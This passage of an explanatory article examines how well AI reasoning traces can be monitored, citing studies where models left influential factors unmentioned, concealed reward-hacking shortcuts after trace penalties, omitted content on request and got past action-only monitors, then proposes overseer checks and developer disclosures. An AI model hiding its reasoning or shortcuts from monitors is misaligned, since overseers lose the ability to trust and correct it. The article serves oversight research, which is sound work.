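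If the model diagnoses a patient correctly in 50% of attempts with the attribute and 40% without it, the attribute accounts for 10 of every 50 correct diagnoses, or a fifth. At least a fifth of the traces behind the correct diagnoses made with the attribute should then cite it as a reason. If only 2% do, the monitorability score is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never cited either as a reason in its traces. The traces can't be rationalizations of an answer it had from the start, because it couldn't reach the diagnosis without writing a trace.

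Most of the attribute's influence passed through the written reasoning, although the text did not acknowledge it. To check whether the attribute acted only after the model had finished the necessary calculation, the researchers took traces written without the attribute and added it just as the model settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

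The experiments covered harmless behaviour in models of up to 31 billion parameters, so they don't show that a model can hide a plan. They also rely on the assumption that an attribute with a noticeable effect is important enough to mention. That assumption is open to objection because a trace can't list every influence on it, but a doctor would want to know about a factor behind a fifth of the correct diagnoses. The score doesn't penalise false claims, so a model that cited every attribute would score perfectly.

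Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring becomes reliable once a model has to reason about the monitored factor for long enough. They cite experiments by Emmons and colleagues (2025) that probably met this condition and found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability. If they are right, reading a model's reasoning protects well against elaborate plans, which the model has to write out, but much less against biases, motives and habits from training.

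### Repetition among other causes

Even if repetition makes traces less informative, it may not be the main reason that newer models are harder to monitor. In its November 2026 study, OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they predict text better, reasoned better without a trace. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase models' control over what they write in a trace.

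draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all the leading laboratories to publish it for their own models. If the link holds, models will need their traces less as pretraining improves, even if no problem ever comes up twice in reinforcement learning.

Architecture matters because it affects how much a model can compute before it writes. Press reports say that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. If the 28-layer model in the earlier example ran every layer twice, it could take 56 steps for each token instead of 28.

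OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) gives independent reason for caution. It compared 12 models on six monitorability tests and found that control over the trace was more closely related to monitorability on some tests, and for some kinds of control, than for others. For example, a model that can leave out a forbidden word when asked may still reveal its intentions by default.

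Training directly against what a trace contains has a clearer effect. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and separate from any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

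If those signs track the actual number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1), while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run without it, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate.

Less direct pressure might do similar damage. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding final answers for looking good could also change the trace, because the same parameters produce both. Yan and Hewitt's experiments showed that faulty rewards can cause this damage too.

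The evidence for these causes is stronger than the evidence for repetition, because none of the studies varied the reuse factor and measured the effect on monitorability. OpenAI's finding about reinforcement learning doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, since more training can mean more repetition, more new problems, or both. Even if an overseer knew that a developer had used every problem only once, they would still have several reasons to worry about the traces.

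### Monitoring in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this lack of control as reassuring for safety. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that monitorability had fallen substantially and that the model can complete a much wider range of tasks without a reasoning trace. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models but that its traces remain "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

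The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, found the same trend. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

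This figure could partly reflect practice on the same or similar problems. Competition mathematics is common in RLVR problem banks and is a known source of contamination. Without a trace, a recalled answer looks the same as one the model worked out through unwritten reasoning. Newly written problems would help separate the two, but in either case a monitor has nothing to read.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they still struggle to do so over very long traces. The tests don't show how often models do this without instructions. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that was given only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

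Reading traces is still useful in addition to watching actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to traces did better than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the unsanctioned agent activity in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends treating trace monitoring as one layer of defence among several. Anwar and colleagues retrained models whose traces had become less informative and found that some of the loss may be reversible.

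### Checks an overseer could run

An overseer who suspects that repetition has affected a model can start by comparing practised problems with fresh equivalents. Making the same kinds of change to problems the model never practised provides a control:

recall gap = (practised − practised, changed) − (unpractised − unpractised, changed)

Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 70% on the practised problems and from 72% to 69% on the others. The recall gap is then 25 − 3 = 22 points. With 200 problems in each of the four sets, the standard error is about 6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

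A large gap shows that the model depends on something specific to the original problems, but not how reliable its traces are on other tasks. Even when the gap is zero, the traces could be rationalizations, because the model may be able to solve both versions without writing out the steps. The overseer also needs to know which problems were used in reinforcement learning, and detectors such as Min-kNN identify them only roughly.

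An overseer could use the same comparison to test monitoring directly, by planting identical hints in practised and fresh problems and checking whether the monitor catches a smaller share of the hint-driven answers on the practised ones. A hint may rarely change an answer the model has memorized, so the test would take many attempts.

Overseers can test whether a model still needs its traces by cutting them short. If the model still reaches the same answer after an early cut on practised problems but not on fresh equivalents, practice has probably made the trace less necessary. With an agent, overseers could cut the trace before an important action and see whether the agent takes the same action anyway. They can mistake useful double-checking for idle text when using this test. Bürger and colleagues' results also mean that showing a model needs its trace isn't enough, since the trace may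 still leave out what influenced the model.

Rechecking an answer after renaming the objects in the task exposes shortcuts such as the lists of trains. When the answer is a program, running it on inputs that the visible tests don't include is a similar check. Neither check needs a trace, so both are useful when traces become less informative. But they work only where answers can be rechecked automatically, they miss shortcuts that don't depend on the names or inputs, and they don't show why the model took a shortcut.

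### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can't run most of these comparisons without knowing how often training reused each problem. An average could hide heavy reuse of a few problems. If a bank has 100,000 problems and training visits 99,000 of them once and the other 1,000 a hundred times each, the average is only 1.99 visits. Developers should publish the distribution of visits per problem, along with the number of attempts per visit and whether new problems are rewrites of old ones. For self-play, they could report the share of questions that repeat an earlier question's method.

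An overseer can use these figures to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the model memorized anything. A model may generalize from a problem it has attempted a million times, or learn a shortcut from problems it has seen once. A low reuse factor also doesn't rule out contamination from pretraining.

Davies and Bearman propose five things for developers to disclose:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the traces and the details of the architecture
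- how easily people can read the traces
- how well the traces reflect the computation behind the answer
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better the monitor does with traces than with actions alone

None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five items, although at least one has reported each. Reuse factors aren't on the list, but reporting them would make several of the items easier to interpret. For example, a good score for how well traces reflect the model's computation is less reassuring if the test used only fresh problems and the model will mostly do work it has practised heavily.

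Access to the traces is the hardest item to obtain, because competitors could train on them and some contain dangerous information. Korbak and colleagues also warn that publishing the traces would put developers under pressure to make them look safe, and training models to produce safe-looking traces could make the traces less informative. Giving access only to a small number of qualified evaluators avoids much of that problem.

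Korbak and colleagues also recommend using monitorability scores to decide which version of a model to deploy. If monitorability falls during training, a developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint. This may sacrifice little accuracy when training has reused the same problems many times, since Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that later passes barely improved accuracy on harder tests. A developer could also replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, as *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power to answer.
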